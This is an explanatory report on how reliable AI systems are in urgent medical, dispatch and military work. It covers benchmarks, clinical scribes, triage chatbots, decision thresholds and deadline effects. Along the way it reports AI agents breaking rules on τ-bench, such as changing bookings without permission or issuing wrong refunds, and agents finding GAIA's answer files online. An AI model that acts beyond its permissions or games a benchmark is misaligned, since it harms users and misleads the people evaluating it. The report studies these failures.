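Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability, the average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores, rose only slightly. According to Princeton University's *Provider*, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 46.7 percent of GAIA's questions correctly and Gemini 3.5 Flash 79.2 percent, while the reliability score rose from 0.74 to 0.84. The two scales are hard to compare because even the worst model on GAIA has a reliability score of 0.69, so it is fairer to compare how much of the remaining shortfall the newer model removed. On GAIA it eliminated 61 percent of its predecessor's errors but only about 38 percent of the gap between the reliability score and 1. On τ-bench it eliminated 53 percent of the errors and about half the gap, so reliability improved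 nearly as much as accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues also found larger gains on τ-bench, and suggest that its structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier.

The dimensions improved unevenly. Calibration got noticeably better, especially in Anthropic's Claude models, although most models remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it fell in some of the newest models. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest accuracy of all 15 models on GAIA but the lowest AUROC, 0.57, so its confidence predicted its failures little better than chance. Small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models have more ways to solve a problem and therefore vary more between runs.

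On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95 percent of their accuracy when faults were injected into tool calls, but only two did when the tasks were reworded. The comparison is uneven because the rewording affected every task, while only about 2 percent of tool calls should have ended in an error that the agent had to deal with. The injector disrupted 20 percent of calls, but the published procedure then retried each disrupted call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 percent chance of recovery. The results therefore show that models are sensitive to wording, but not that they can cope with a failing network. Sensitivity to wording is a particular concern in urgent work, where people type hurriedly and leave words out.

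The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two new Gemini models. It also blocked several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including online copies of the answer file. The new models were much more accurate, but Princeton University found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Opus 4.7 was the only model that consistently underestimated its chances of success on GAIA. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 reached 79.5 percent accuracy and a reliability score of 0.89, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.2 reached 60.3 percent and 0.81, according to the university's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

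These scores don't establish how reliable the best current systems are, because newer models have since appeared. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), and Anthropic has followed Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A newer model also doesn't always do better on a given job. In Toloka's *GPT 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting*, versions of GPT-5.6 scored 3.7 to 8.7 points below GPT-5.5 on 711 office workflows.

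### From office tasks to urgent work

If models improved until they were always right, they would also be perfectly consistent, and separate measures of reliability would be unnecessary. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but point out that current models are far from perfect accuracy. They estimate that an autonomous system in high-stakes work would need to be right between 99.9 and 99.999 percent of the time before the pattern of its errors stopped mattering. They based that range on judgement rather than on their experiments, and showing that a system meets it would take a very large number of trials.

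They set a lower standard for assistants whose work a person reviews. In their view, an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable if it acted alone. The difference is smaller in operational use, because a reviewer with a minute per item will miss some errors that a reviewer with an hour would catch.

Neither GAIA nor τ-bench involves patients, an enemy or comparable deadlines. The team also tried only one set of supporting software on each test, and τ-bench had 26 tasks, so each task accounts for nearly 4 percentage points of accuracy. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) proposes more formal statistics for measuring how much an agent's answers and actions change when only the wording of a request changes. A hospital or an army can't assume the published scores apply to its own work, but it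 can use the same procedure there, for example by giving a system the same casualty report five times and then giving it reworded versions.

The overall score is also a poor basis for choosing a system, because its equal weights are arbitrary. Princeton University's *Agent* gives GPT-5.5 scores on GAIA of 0.61 for consistency, 0.80 for predictability and 0.95 for robustness, which average 0.79. For someone who needs the same answer every time, the consistency score is more relevant than the average. Rabanser and colleagues advise users to examine the individual measures and change the weights to suit the job.

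### Severity and the limits of an average

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score, because averaging it with the other dimensions could hide rare disasters. They had GPT-4o read the record of each task and look for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission or refunding the wrong amount. The safety score is

S = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

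where a violation counts as 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high, and only the worst violation in each task counts. Recent models broke fewer rules than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

The safety score is also an average, so it can hide the same disasters. An agent that commits one high-severity violation in 100 tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits four low-severity ones. GPT-5.5 scored 0.962 on τ-bench. It broke a rule in 6.4 percent of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6. Since only a high-severity violation counts for more than 0.5, at least a fifth of those tasks must have included one. A high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one, which may be reasonable for airline refunds but not for work in which errors range from a misspelled name to a death.

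## Errors that can kill and when a system should decline to answer

Whether an error kills depends largely on whether someone can catch or reverse it in time. The most dangerous errors have irreversible effects, reach the patient or the target without a further check, look like correct answers, and recur wherever the same system is in use. A wrong dose in a draft note does no harm until someone gives the drug, and a pharmacist may catch it first. If software sends the same dose straight to an infusion pump, the first sign of the mistake may be the patient's reaction.

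A plausible error can be worse than an absurd one because it is harder to notice. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes software that listened to consultations and drafted the notes in Dutch. The software turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into the Dutch for "plant care", and nebivolol, a heart medicine, into a remark that the patient reported no fun. No cardiologist would act on either. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports a test on simulated medication histories in which software recorded a 145 mg product as 160 mg and a prawn allergy as no known allergies. Those entries look normal, so only someone who checks with the packet or the patient will find the mistakes. A general warning that AI makes mistakes may not prompt anyone to check, since *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026)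 found that such warnings had weak and mixed effects on what people do.

An error in one model can endanger patients everywhere the model is used. A tired doctor who misremembers a dose endangers the patients of one shift, but if 500 hospitals use a model that has learned the wrong dose, all of them get the same wrong answer at once. They also can't discover the error by comparing their answers.

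### Wrong content and missing content

An error of commission gives the user something false, such as a wrong dose or a false target. An error of omission leaves something out, such as an emergency, a warning, or the hospital next to a building on a target list. A reader can check a false statement against its source, but has to know already what should be there to notice an omission.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) measured omissions and hallucinations in notes from ordinary clinic visits. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe, which records the conversation and drafts the note, for 7,545 notes. They checked 356 of the drafts and scored each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it might do if left uncorrected. Omissions were the most common error, appearing in 18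 percent of the notes. Hallucinations appeared in 11.5 percent, and 9.3 percent contained real remarks from the visit that the software had misattributed or wrongly included.

Hallucinations were rarer than omissions but more often serious. Nine of the 41 hallucinations scored 4 or 5, compared with 7 of the 64 omissions. In all, 19 notes, or 5.3 percent, contained an error that risked serious harm. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had never proposed. Another left out the weight loss and fatigue the patient had described.

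If the checked notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained an error of that severity before correction. The physicians were volunteers who rated their own visits, usually about four hours later. The true number of omissions may be higher, because they could not have counted details that the software left out and they had forgotten. Physicians left 15 percent of the 960 notes with editing records unchanged. Some of these may have needed no changes, since two-thirds of the checked drafts had no reported problems, but nobody knows how many were correct.

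In the simulated medication histories the balance was reversed, with 36 errors of commission and 10 of omission among 2,160 recorded items. The software could use video as well as sound and had a set list of details to record, which probably made omissions less likely. The prawn allergy error counts as a commission in that study because the software wrote something false, but it has the same effect on the patient as a missing warning.

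### When to act on an uncertain warning

A dispatcher often has to decide whether to act before knowing if an emergency is real. Let p be the probability that it is real, L_false the loss from acting when it isn't (a false positive), and L_miss the loss from failing to act when it is (a false negative). Each loss is measured against the right decision in that case.

Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) · L_false. Holding back has an expected loss of p · L_miss. Acting is therefore better when

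p · L_miss > (1 − p) · L_false

and solving for p gives

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If they are equal, it is 50 percent.

If missing a cardiac arrest is 50 times as bad as sending an ambulance for nothing, the threshold for sending one is a 1/51 chance of an arrest, or about 2 percent. A dispatcher who puts the chance at 5 percent should therefore send the ambulance, even though 19 out of 20 such trips will be unnecessary.

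Suppose a drone crew sees a vehicle that may carry either fighters or a family. If killing the family is 50 times as bad as letting the fighters go, perhaps because there will be another chance to stop them, the crew should fire only if the probability that the vehicle carries fighters is above 50/51, or about 98 percent. At 90 percent, they should hold fire. The ratios are invented, but they show why a confidence score far higher than needed to send an ambulance may be far too low for a strike.

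The threshold can also change from one hour to the next. If the vehicle is driving toward a crowded checkpoint, L_miss rises and the threshold falls. If a city has one ambulance left, L_false and the threshold rise, because the next caller may need that ambulance. A threshold that a vendor fixes in advance can't suit all these situations. The same losses should determine the fallback action, which is what people do when no usable answer arrives in time. The fallback for an ambulance call is to send one, and the fallback for a strike on a vehicle that poses no immediate threat is to wait.

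### Rare emergencies and false alarms

Users often overestimate p because they confuse it with the accuracy of the system. Imagine software that listens for an emergency present in 1 percent of calls. It has a sensitivity of 95 percent, meaning that it flags 95 percent of real emergencies, and a specificity of 95 percent, meaning that it stays quiet on 95 percent of the other calls. Out of 10,000 calls, 100 are emergencies and the software flags 95 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 others, which is 495. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16 percent, are true. In general,

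share of alarms that are true = sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

where s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and π the prevalence, the share of cases in which the emergency is present. For half the alarms to be true at the same prevalence and sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99 percent.

A dispatcher should send an ambulance in response to an alarm that is true 16 percent of the time, because that is well above the 2 percent threshold for sending one. The same alarm is far below the 98 percent threshold for a strike, and a crew that fired on every such alarm would be wrong about five times out of six.

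Copenhagen's emergency service tested this kind of alarm on real calls. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), software listened to each call and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a computer decided at random whether the dispatcher would see an alert. The software processed 169,049 calls over 16 months, of which 1,110 (0.7 percent) concerned cardiac arrests. It was down for another quarter of the calls the service received.

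| Measure | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arrests recognised (sensitivity) | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Share of other calls correctly left alone (specificity) | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Share of alarms that were true | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The software found more arrests, but showing dispatchers its alerts made no clear difference to how many they recognised. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 percent of arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5 percent when they didn't, a gap that chance could explain. Both figures are higher than 77.5 percent because the comparison covers only arrests that the software had flagged. The alerts didn't make recognition faster either. Dispatchers were free to ignore the alerts and had reason to, because more than four in five were false.

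Blomberg and colleagues also calculated that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full emergency response, an increase of 2.7 percent. That is about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest, so in the calls where software and dispatcher disagreed, the chance of an arrest was about 3.4 percent. By the rule for acting, obeying the alerts was right if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as a needless response. Many people would accept that ratio, but recognising an arrest does not always save the patient. In the trial, the patient's heart started beating again in about 30 percent of cases, and not all such patients survive.

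A Swedish trial avoided the threshold. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied moments when more low-priority patients were waiting than there were ambulances, so dispatchers needed only to rank them by risk. According to a review by Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, nurses prioritised correctly in 68.3 percent of cases with the software's risk scores and 62.5 percent without them. The gain was barely statistically significant, and the reviewers rated the trial's risk of bias as high.

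These are the only two randomised trials among the 18 studies from 2021 to 2026 that Lee and colleagues found. Eleven of the others developed models on past data, but none of the eleven tested its model on independent outside data or checked calibration. A dispatch centre therefore has no grounds for using their scores as p in the rule.

One of those eleven, by Wang and colleagues, also shows how accuracy can mislead. Their model assigned the right urgency to 60.8 percent of calls, and call-centre specialists did so for 47.6 percent. The model overrated the urgency of fewer calls (31.1 percent against 45.7) but underrated more (8.1 percent against 6.7). For every 1,000 calls, that is 146 fewer overrated and 14 more underrated. If underrating a call is more than about ten times as bad as overrating one, the specialists are the better choice despite their lower accuracy.

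### When to decline to answer

The rule for abstention has the same structure. The nine-point penalty that Kalai and colleagues matched to a 90 percent threshold is one case of a general formula. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right gains on average by answering when

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0

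Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty therefore sets the threshold exactly. A 50 percent threshold requires a penalty of 1 point, a 75 percent threshold requires 3 points, and a 99 percent threshold requires 99 points.

This is the rule for acting, with the penalty in place of L_false and the point forgone by not answering in place of L_miss. A hospital that considers a wrong dose 99 times as harmful as a right one is helpful should want the model to decline to answer when p is below 99 percent. The formula does not help the model estimate p. The quality of that estimate depends on the model's calibration and discrimination.

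A system in doubt can also ask a question, which is often better than answering or declining. Asking makes sense when the reply could move p across the threshold and there is time to wait for it. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models on medical cases whose details arrived in stages. When a case still lacked information they needed, the models often advised non-urgent care instead of asking for it. They also tended to downgrade urgent cases to non-urgent, which is more dangerous than the reverse.

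Advice to see a professional is a partial form of abstention, but it is useful only if it varies with the case. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted how often models gave such advice in 855 mental-health answers each. The share ranged from 63.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 97.7 percent for Grok 4.3. Among newer models, it was 84.9 percent for Claude Opus 5 and between 90 and 96 percent for the three versions of GPT-5.6. The study attributes the spread to each developer's house style, since all the models faced the same questions. A referral that appears in nearly every answer may be sound advice, but it can't help readers recognise when they urgently need a doctor.

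### Triage advice to the public

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* the next month, tested the chatbot on 30 scenarios written by clinicians. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history and another with findings such as laboratory results. The researchers ran each of the 60 texts in 16 variations, changing the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether friends or relatives had played down the symptoms. In each of the 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department at once.

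ChatGPT Health advised waiting for an appointment within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of its 64 responses to clear emergencies, or 52 percent. All 64 responses concerned either an asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the misses, or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, which accounted for the other 5. In the asthma case, it identified a slightly raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing, then discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it missed no emergencies in 128 responses.

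It erred in the other direction on minor complaints, rating them too urgent in 83 of 128 responses, though it sent none of those patients to the emergency department. Its mistakes therefore tended towards the middle of the scale. For some borderline cases, the physicians who set the standard accepted either an appointment within 48 hours or the emergency department, and the system chose the appointment 73 percent of the time. If a missed emergency is much worse than a wasted trip, it should choose the emergency department when in doubt.

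The test also included a 27-year-old patient who described having thought about taking a lot of pills. With only that description, all 16 responses carried a banner pointing to a suicide crisis line. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the danger, none of the 16 responses did. This failure is silent because a user who has never seen the banner cannot know that it is missing.

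Researchers disagree about how far the 52 percent figure generalises. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other leading models on the basic versions of the same 60 texts. Under the original instructions, which required a single-letter answer and forbade questions, the models underrated 17 percent of the emergencies. When the researchers rewrote the texts as a patient might and let the models answer freely, that share rose to 50 percent. When they kept the rewritten texts but required a single-letter answer, it fell to 21 percent.

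The 50 percent figure makes the free answers look more negligent than they were. Every answer counted as a miss was classed as advising care within 24 to 48 hours, and the typical advice was to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models told patients to check their blood sugar and ketones, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. A clinician who audited the answers also disagreed with the original study that the asthma case could only be an emergency.

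Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so they can't show that its misses were harmless. ChatGPT Health answered those tests with a letter, and most of the other models did better than it in that format. Their work does show that a rate based on two conditions and one answer format should not be quoted as the share of emergencies a chatbot misses. In a much smaller test, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergencies to hospital, while the British health service's online symptom checker referred one of them, acute glaucoma, to a telephone nurse. Five cases are too few to rank the three tools.

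All these tests give the model a tidy description of the patient. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied what happens when ordinary people write the description instead. They randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to work through medical scenarios using either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

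When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 percent of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5 percent and less than 44.2 percent of the time, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming conditions.

Information was lost in both directions between users and the model. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out facts the model needed. A relevant condition came up in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often didn't include it in their final answer. Two people sent very similar descriptions of symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark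 room.

The data date from autumn 2024, and the models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old. Newer models might do better with real users, but higher test scores alone wouldn't show that they do. Bean and colleagues found that neither performance on medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients reliably predicted how real users would fare.

### When nobody else can help

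One objection to abstention is that declining to answer can also kill. Saying "I don't know" on a test harms no one, but a parent with a feverish child and no clinic within a day's travel may do worse with a chatbot that declines to answer than with one that gives an answer that is probably right.

The rule can take this into account by giving abstention a value of its own. Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong answer −k, and declining a. Answering is better when p − (1 − p)k > a, or

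p > (k + a) / (k + 1)

With k at 9 and a at 0, the threshold is 90 percent, as before. If a doctor down the corridor would provide half the benefit of a right answer, a is 0.5 and the threshold rises to 95 percent. If not answering leaves the patient in serious danger, a might be −4, and the threshold falls to 50 percent. But a wrong answer also does more harm when nobody is there to correct it. If isolation raises k from 9 to 19 and a stays at −4, the threshold rises to 75 percent. Scarcity is therefore a reason to answer more often, though the effect may be smaller than the objection implies.

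Sub-Saharan Africa does have a shortage of doctors, with about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people against an average of 3.9 in the mostly wealthy OECD countries, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* adds that frontline staff there often have no experienced clinician to consult. Yet in low- and middle-income countries, 60 percent of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system. So for many patients, the alternative to AI is an overstretched health worker rather than nobody.

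Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult for the clinical officers who provide most of its care. These officers have three years of training and an internship. The tool runs on GPT-4o and reads the patient's record as the officer fills it in. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the officer may open, and red for a warning the officer must read before going on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits and compared those to officers who had the tool with those to officers who did not. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. By the study's estimate, the tool prevents one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits.

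This is one of the most favourable results from live care, though staff at Penda and OpenAI wrote the study. Part of the success came from choosing when to interrupt. An early version showed a red alert for gaps in the patient's history so often that it risked alert fatigue. Penda relaxed that threshold but kept red alerts for missing vital signs, because an officer can't safely choose tests or a diagnosis without them.

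Fewer errors in the records did not clearly lead to healthier patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent of the others were not feeling better, but this difference could be due to chance. Agweyu and colleagues ran a randomised trial of an almost identical tool at Penda, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients with the tool and 2.0 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

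Diagnoses and treatment plans were again better with the tool, and reviewers attributed no serious harm to it. But the trial was too small to rule out rare harms, and detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. An expert panel examined the advice behind 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 pieces of it unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

AI Consult can stay quiet because a trained person is already in the room. A chatbot used at home has no such backup, but it can decline to diagnose and still help by listing danger signs or telling the user to call an ambulance. This makes abstention much less harmful wherever an ambulance will come. If no ambulance will come, the objection to abstaining still holds, and the system should probably give its best answer and state how uncertain that answer is.

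### What the rule leaves open

The threshold for acting can reveal a contradiction between what an institution says and what it does. A probability threshold of t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. If a hospital considers a missed brain bleed 50 times as bad as an unnecessary scan but sets its software to flag only cases with a probability above 10 percent, it is acting as though the ratio were 9. Either the threshold or the stated ratio is wrong.

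The ratio can't be determined by arithmetic. People disagree about whether killing a bystander is worse than failing to prevent a death, whether a commander may value his own soldiers' lives above those of foreign civilians, and whether any number of wasted ambulance journeys is as bad as the loss of one life. Someone who believes that certain killings are never permissible can set L_false to infinity. The threshold then becomes 100 percent, which no real evidence reaches, so the rule just restates the prohibition.

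Expected loss also does not depend on who bears it. When Blomberg's team later examined the errors of cardiac-arrest software in live use, language barriers were one common feature of the arrests it missed, according to Lee and colleagues. A system could meet its target for the whole city even if most of its misses occurred in calls from people who speak the language poorly. Whether a better average for everyone else justifies that is a question of fairness, which p, L_false and L_miss do not measure.

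Someone chooses the ratio in any case, often without writing it down. At Penda, staff chose it by editing the instructions and examples that define when the model should issue a red alert.

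## What deadlines do to the machine's answers

Under a deadline, a capable model may reach the right answer too late to be useful, give a wrong answer because its reasoning was cut short, or misjudge how much time it has. A faster server helps the model answer on time, but it doesn't help a model that abandons its reasoning when told to hurry.

### Right answers that arrive too late

In automated laboratories, for example, some reactions must stop after 35 seconds. If a language model has not chosen the next step by the deadline, the laboratory's software carries out a fallback action, such as rejecting the sample. The model's answer is useful only if it arrives on time and differs from the fallback, because otherwise the laboratory does what it would have done without the model.

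*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) shows that a common way of evaluating models goes wrong under deadlines. An evaluator measures the share of answers that arrive on time and the average improvement over the fallback across all answers, and multiplies the two. Suppose every answer is valid, the average gain is 0.2 and half the answers are on time, so the predicted gain is 0.1. If the model is slowest on the cases where it helps most, on-time answers might gain only 0.05 and late ones 0.35. Late answers are discarded, so the actual gain is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a quarter of the prediction.

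To derive the error in general, let π be the share of answers that are valid. Among those, let T be 1 for an on-time answer and 0 for a late one, let v be an answer's gain over the fallback, and let E stand for an average. The prediction is π · E[T] · E[v]. The delivered gain is π · E[Tv], because T sets the gain of every late answer to zero. The overprediction is therefore

B = π · E[T] · E[v] − π · E[Tv] = −π · Cov(T, v)

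The covariance is negative when late answers tend to be the valuable ones, which makes B positive. With t as the on-time share, E[Tv] equals t · v_on and E[v] equals t · v_on + (1 − t) · v_late, where v_on and v_late are the average gains of on-time and late answers. Substituting these gives

B = π · t · (1 − t) · (v_late − v_on)

With the figures above, late answers gain 0.3 more than on-time ones, so B comes to 0.075, which is exactly how far the prediction overshot. Multiplying the averages gives the right result when every answer meets the deadline or every answer misses it. For a given difference in value, the error is largest when half are late.

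Barazandeh and colleagues tested this on invented decisions about samples of optical fibre and quantum dots, for which they could calculate the best choice exactly. Accepting a good sample earned about 1 point, accepting a bad one lost about 1, and rejecting either earned almost nothing. They compared two modes of Claude Haiku 5.5, one that answers directly and another that can reason first.

With no deadline, thinking cut regret, the average shortfall from the best possible choice, from 0.268 in the fast mode to 0.057 over 1,200 decisions. Most of the fast mode's regret came from asking to continue work on a sample it should have accepted, when no time for further work remained. Much of the benefit of thinking therefore came from detecting that time had run out.

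The researchers then recorded answers to another 1,200 decisions and compared their arrival times with a deadline of 2.1 seconds. About 45 percent of the thinking answers met it. Those gained 0.051 on average, while the late ones would have gained 0.251. Of the on-time answers, 96 percent had used no reasoning. Within groups of similar decisions, multiplying the averages predicted a gain of 0.047 per decision, about the same as for the fast mode, but the actual gain from thinking was 0.023.

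A repeat on 300 new decisions confirmed that late answers were worth more, but this time thinking did slightly better than the fast mode, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that the usual calculation overstates the value of thinking is therefore stronger than the evidence about which mode to use at 2.1 seconds. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, decided well in its fast mode and showed no clear deadline effect.

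The share of late answers also depends on when the clock starts. In a separate test, the researchers started it when a measurement became available instead of when their software sent the request. Preparing and spacing out the requests took a median of 4.6 seconds, so at least 96.5 percent of answers in each mode missed the 2.1-second deadline. A hospital that times only the model would overlook such a delay.

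### When everyone asks at once

Arrival time also depends on how many other people are using the system. Barazandeh and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on a single graphics processor and sent it bursts of simultaneous requests. The share of answers in thinking mode that were valid and arrived within 45 seconds fell from 79.2 percent with 8 requests in a burst to 1.4 percent with 56.

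The server's total output tripled, so an engineer watching only that figure would have thought it was coping well. But each thinking answer came out at about half the speed, 17.4 tokens per second instead of 35.8, and its first token appeared after about 10 seconds instead of 2. If an answer has n tokens, its first token appears after t₀ seconds and the rest follow at r tokens per second, it meets a deadline of s seconds only if roughly

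n ≤ r · (s − t₀)

A 45-second deadline limits an answer to about 1,500 tokens at low load (35.8 × 43) and about 600 at high load (17.4 × 35). The median thinking answer at high load used about 1,260 tokens. Fast answers were seven tokens long, and all arrived on time at both loads.

A crisis is likely to resemble the 56-request burst more than an ordinary day does. The researchers had first simulated 56 laboratories working at their own pace, with the model's thinking turned off, and the requests were spread out enough that they did not fully load the processor. After a train crash or a missile attack, dispatchers, triage nurses and staff officers who share a system all turn to it within minutes, often with unusual cases that need longer reasoning. Average response times from a quiet month would not show how long they would have to wait.

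A large provider can move capacity from less urgent customers, so the exact figures from one processor will not apply to it. But spare capacity may be scarce, and the Pentagon's AI chief has already said that there isn't enough. An overloaded service may still be able to give short answers quickly, though. When the researchers switched 42 of the other requests in a burst of 56 from the fast mode to thinking, the fast answers they were monitoring took only 0.15 seconds longer on average.

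### Reasoning cut short

The obvious way to prevent late answers is to stop the model sooner. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of doing this. They let open models finish reasoning on math and programming problems, then reran the problems and interrupted the reasoning at points between 10 and 90 percent of its full length.

When researchers forced the models to stop reasoning early, accuracy usually rose with the amount of reasoning already completed. On hard problems, though, the models often continued reasoning inside the answer, sometimes in code comments, and some answers grew to ten times their normal length. The researchers call this reasoning leakage. Because of it, limiting only the reasoning doesn't guarantee a quick answer.

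Asking models to answer faster caused a different failure. They stayed accurate on easy problems, but on hard ones some models stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues call this panic, and it reduced accuracy by up to 30 percent. Asking a model to hurry near the end of its reasoning sometimes made the output longer, because the model used tokens on the request itself.

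Facts can also change while a model is reasoning. When the researchers inserted a correction to the problem late in the reasoning, accuracy fell by up to 60 percent. Models often treated the correction as suspect and kept using the original figures. Adding a statement that the user had verified the update solved this on the easier problems. The same statement might make a model more likely to accept a false update, but the researchers tested only useful ones. They also couldn't interrupt the leading commercial models, because the providers don't let outsiders intervene in the reasoning.

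Putting a token budget in the prompt doesn't reliably control the length of the model's output either. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256 and 735 when asked for 1,024. The software around the model therefore has to enforce the limit. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) describes a way to do this without losing the answer. The prompt includes a warning that the model may have to stop early, and shortly before the limit the software inserts the words "Time's Up!", leaving enough tokens for a conclusion.

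Developers can also train models to be brief. In *PaceReasoner* (2026), short answers were within 5 percentage points of the accuracy of long ones in 6 of 12 model-task combinations, while using 69 to 96 percent fewer tokens. All six involved common-sense or graduate-level science questions, and the gap was wider on the mathematics tests. A small gap can also mean that short and long answers are both often wrong. The smallest model was right only 37 percent of the time on the science questions, even with long reasoning.

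Models can reason less even without a deadline. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put irrelevant text from Shakespeare's plays before science and mathematics problems, asked two questions at once, or placed an unrelated exchange before the question. Models used up to 74 percent fewer reasoning tokens, and most of the reduction came after they had found a first answer, when they would normally check it.

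The loss of accuracy varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash lost less than one percentage point on science questions in the condition with the 74 percent cut, while gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3 to 57.6 percent when the Shakespeare came first. Operational prompts often contain long logs and old messages, so removing irrelevant material may improve an answer as well as speed it up.

### Failing to act and acting wrongly

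Games that keep moving while a model reasons let researchers compare the harm from waiting with the harm from haste. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built Real-Time Reasoning Gym from three such games, in which an agent crosses a busy road, steers a snake towards food, or cooks with a partner. The game advances after a fixed number of tokens. If the agent has not chosen a move by then, it defaults to moving in the same direction in the first two games and standing idle in the third.

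An agent that planned at length with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.92 out of 1 when each step allowed 32,000 tokens and 0.05 when it allowed 4,000. The agent often acted on outdated plans. In one game, its snake moved forward while the agent was still reasoning, then hit a wall by following the old plan. A quicker agent, built on DeepSeek-V3, kept up with the pace but handled complexity poorly, scoring 0.89 on easy games and 0.15 on hard ones.

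Wen and colleagues then ran both models in parallel, letting the quick one read the slow one's unfinished reasoning. The combination's score fell only to 0.58 under the greatest time pressure and 0.50 on the hard games. It also did best when the researchers measured time by the clock instead of in tokens, but each step of that test lasted six minutes, far too long for a driver or a dispatcher.

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to handle the trade-off on its own in two games, Snake and the road-crossing game Frogger. During training, the game kept moving and new positions reached the model while it reasoned, and the time per step gradually shrank. When they cut the allowance from 400 tokens per step to 50, the model's reward fell 18 percent on the kinds of task it had trained on and 31 percent on a new kind.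 The reward fell 43 and 54 percent for a model trained with a fixed cap on its reasoning, and at least 97 percent for one trained in games that paused while it reasoned.

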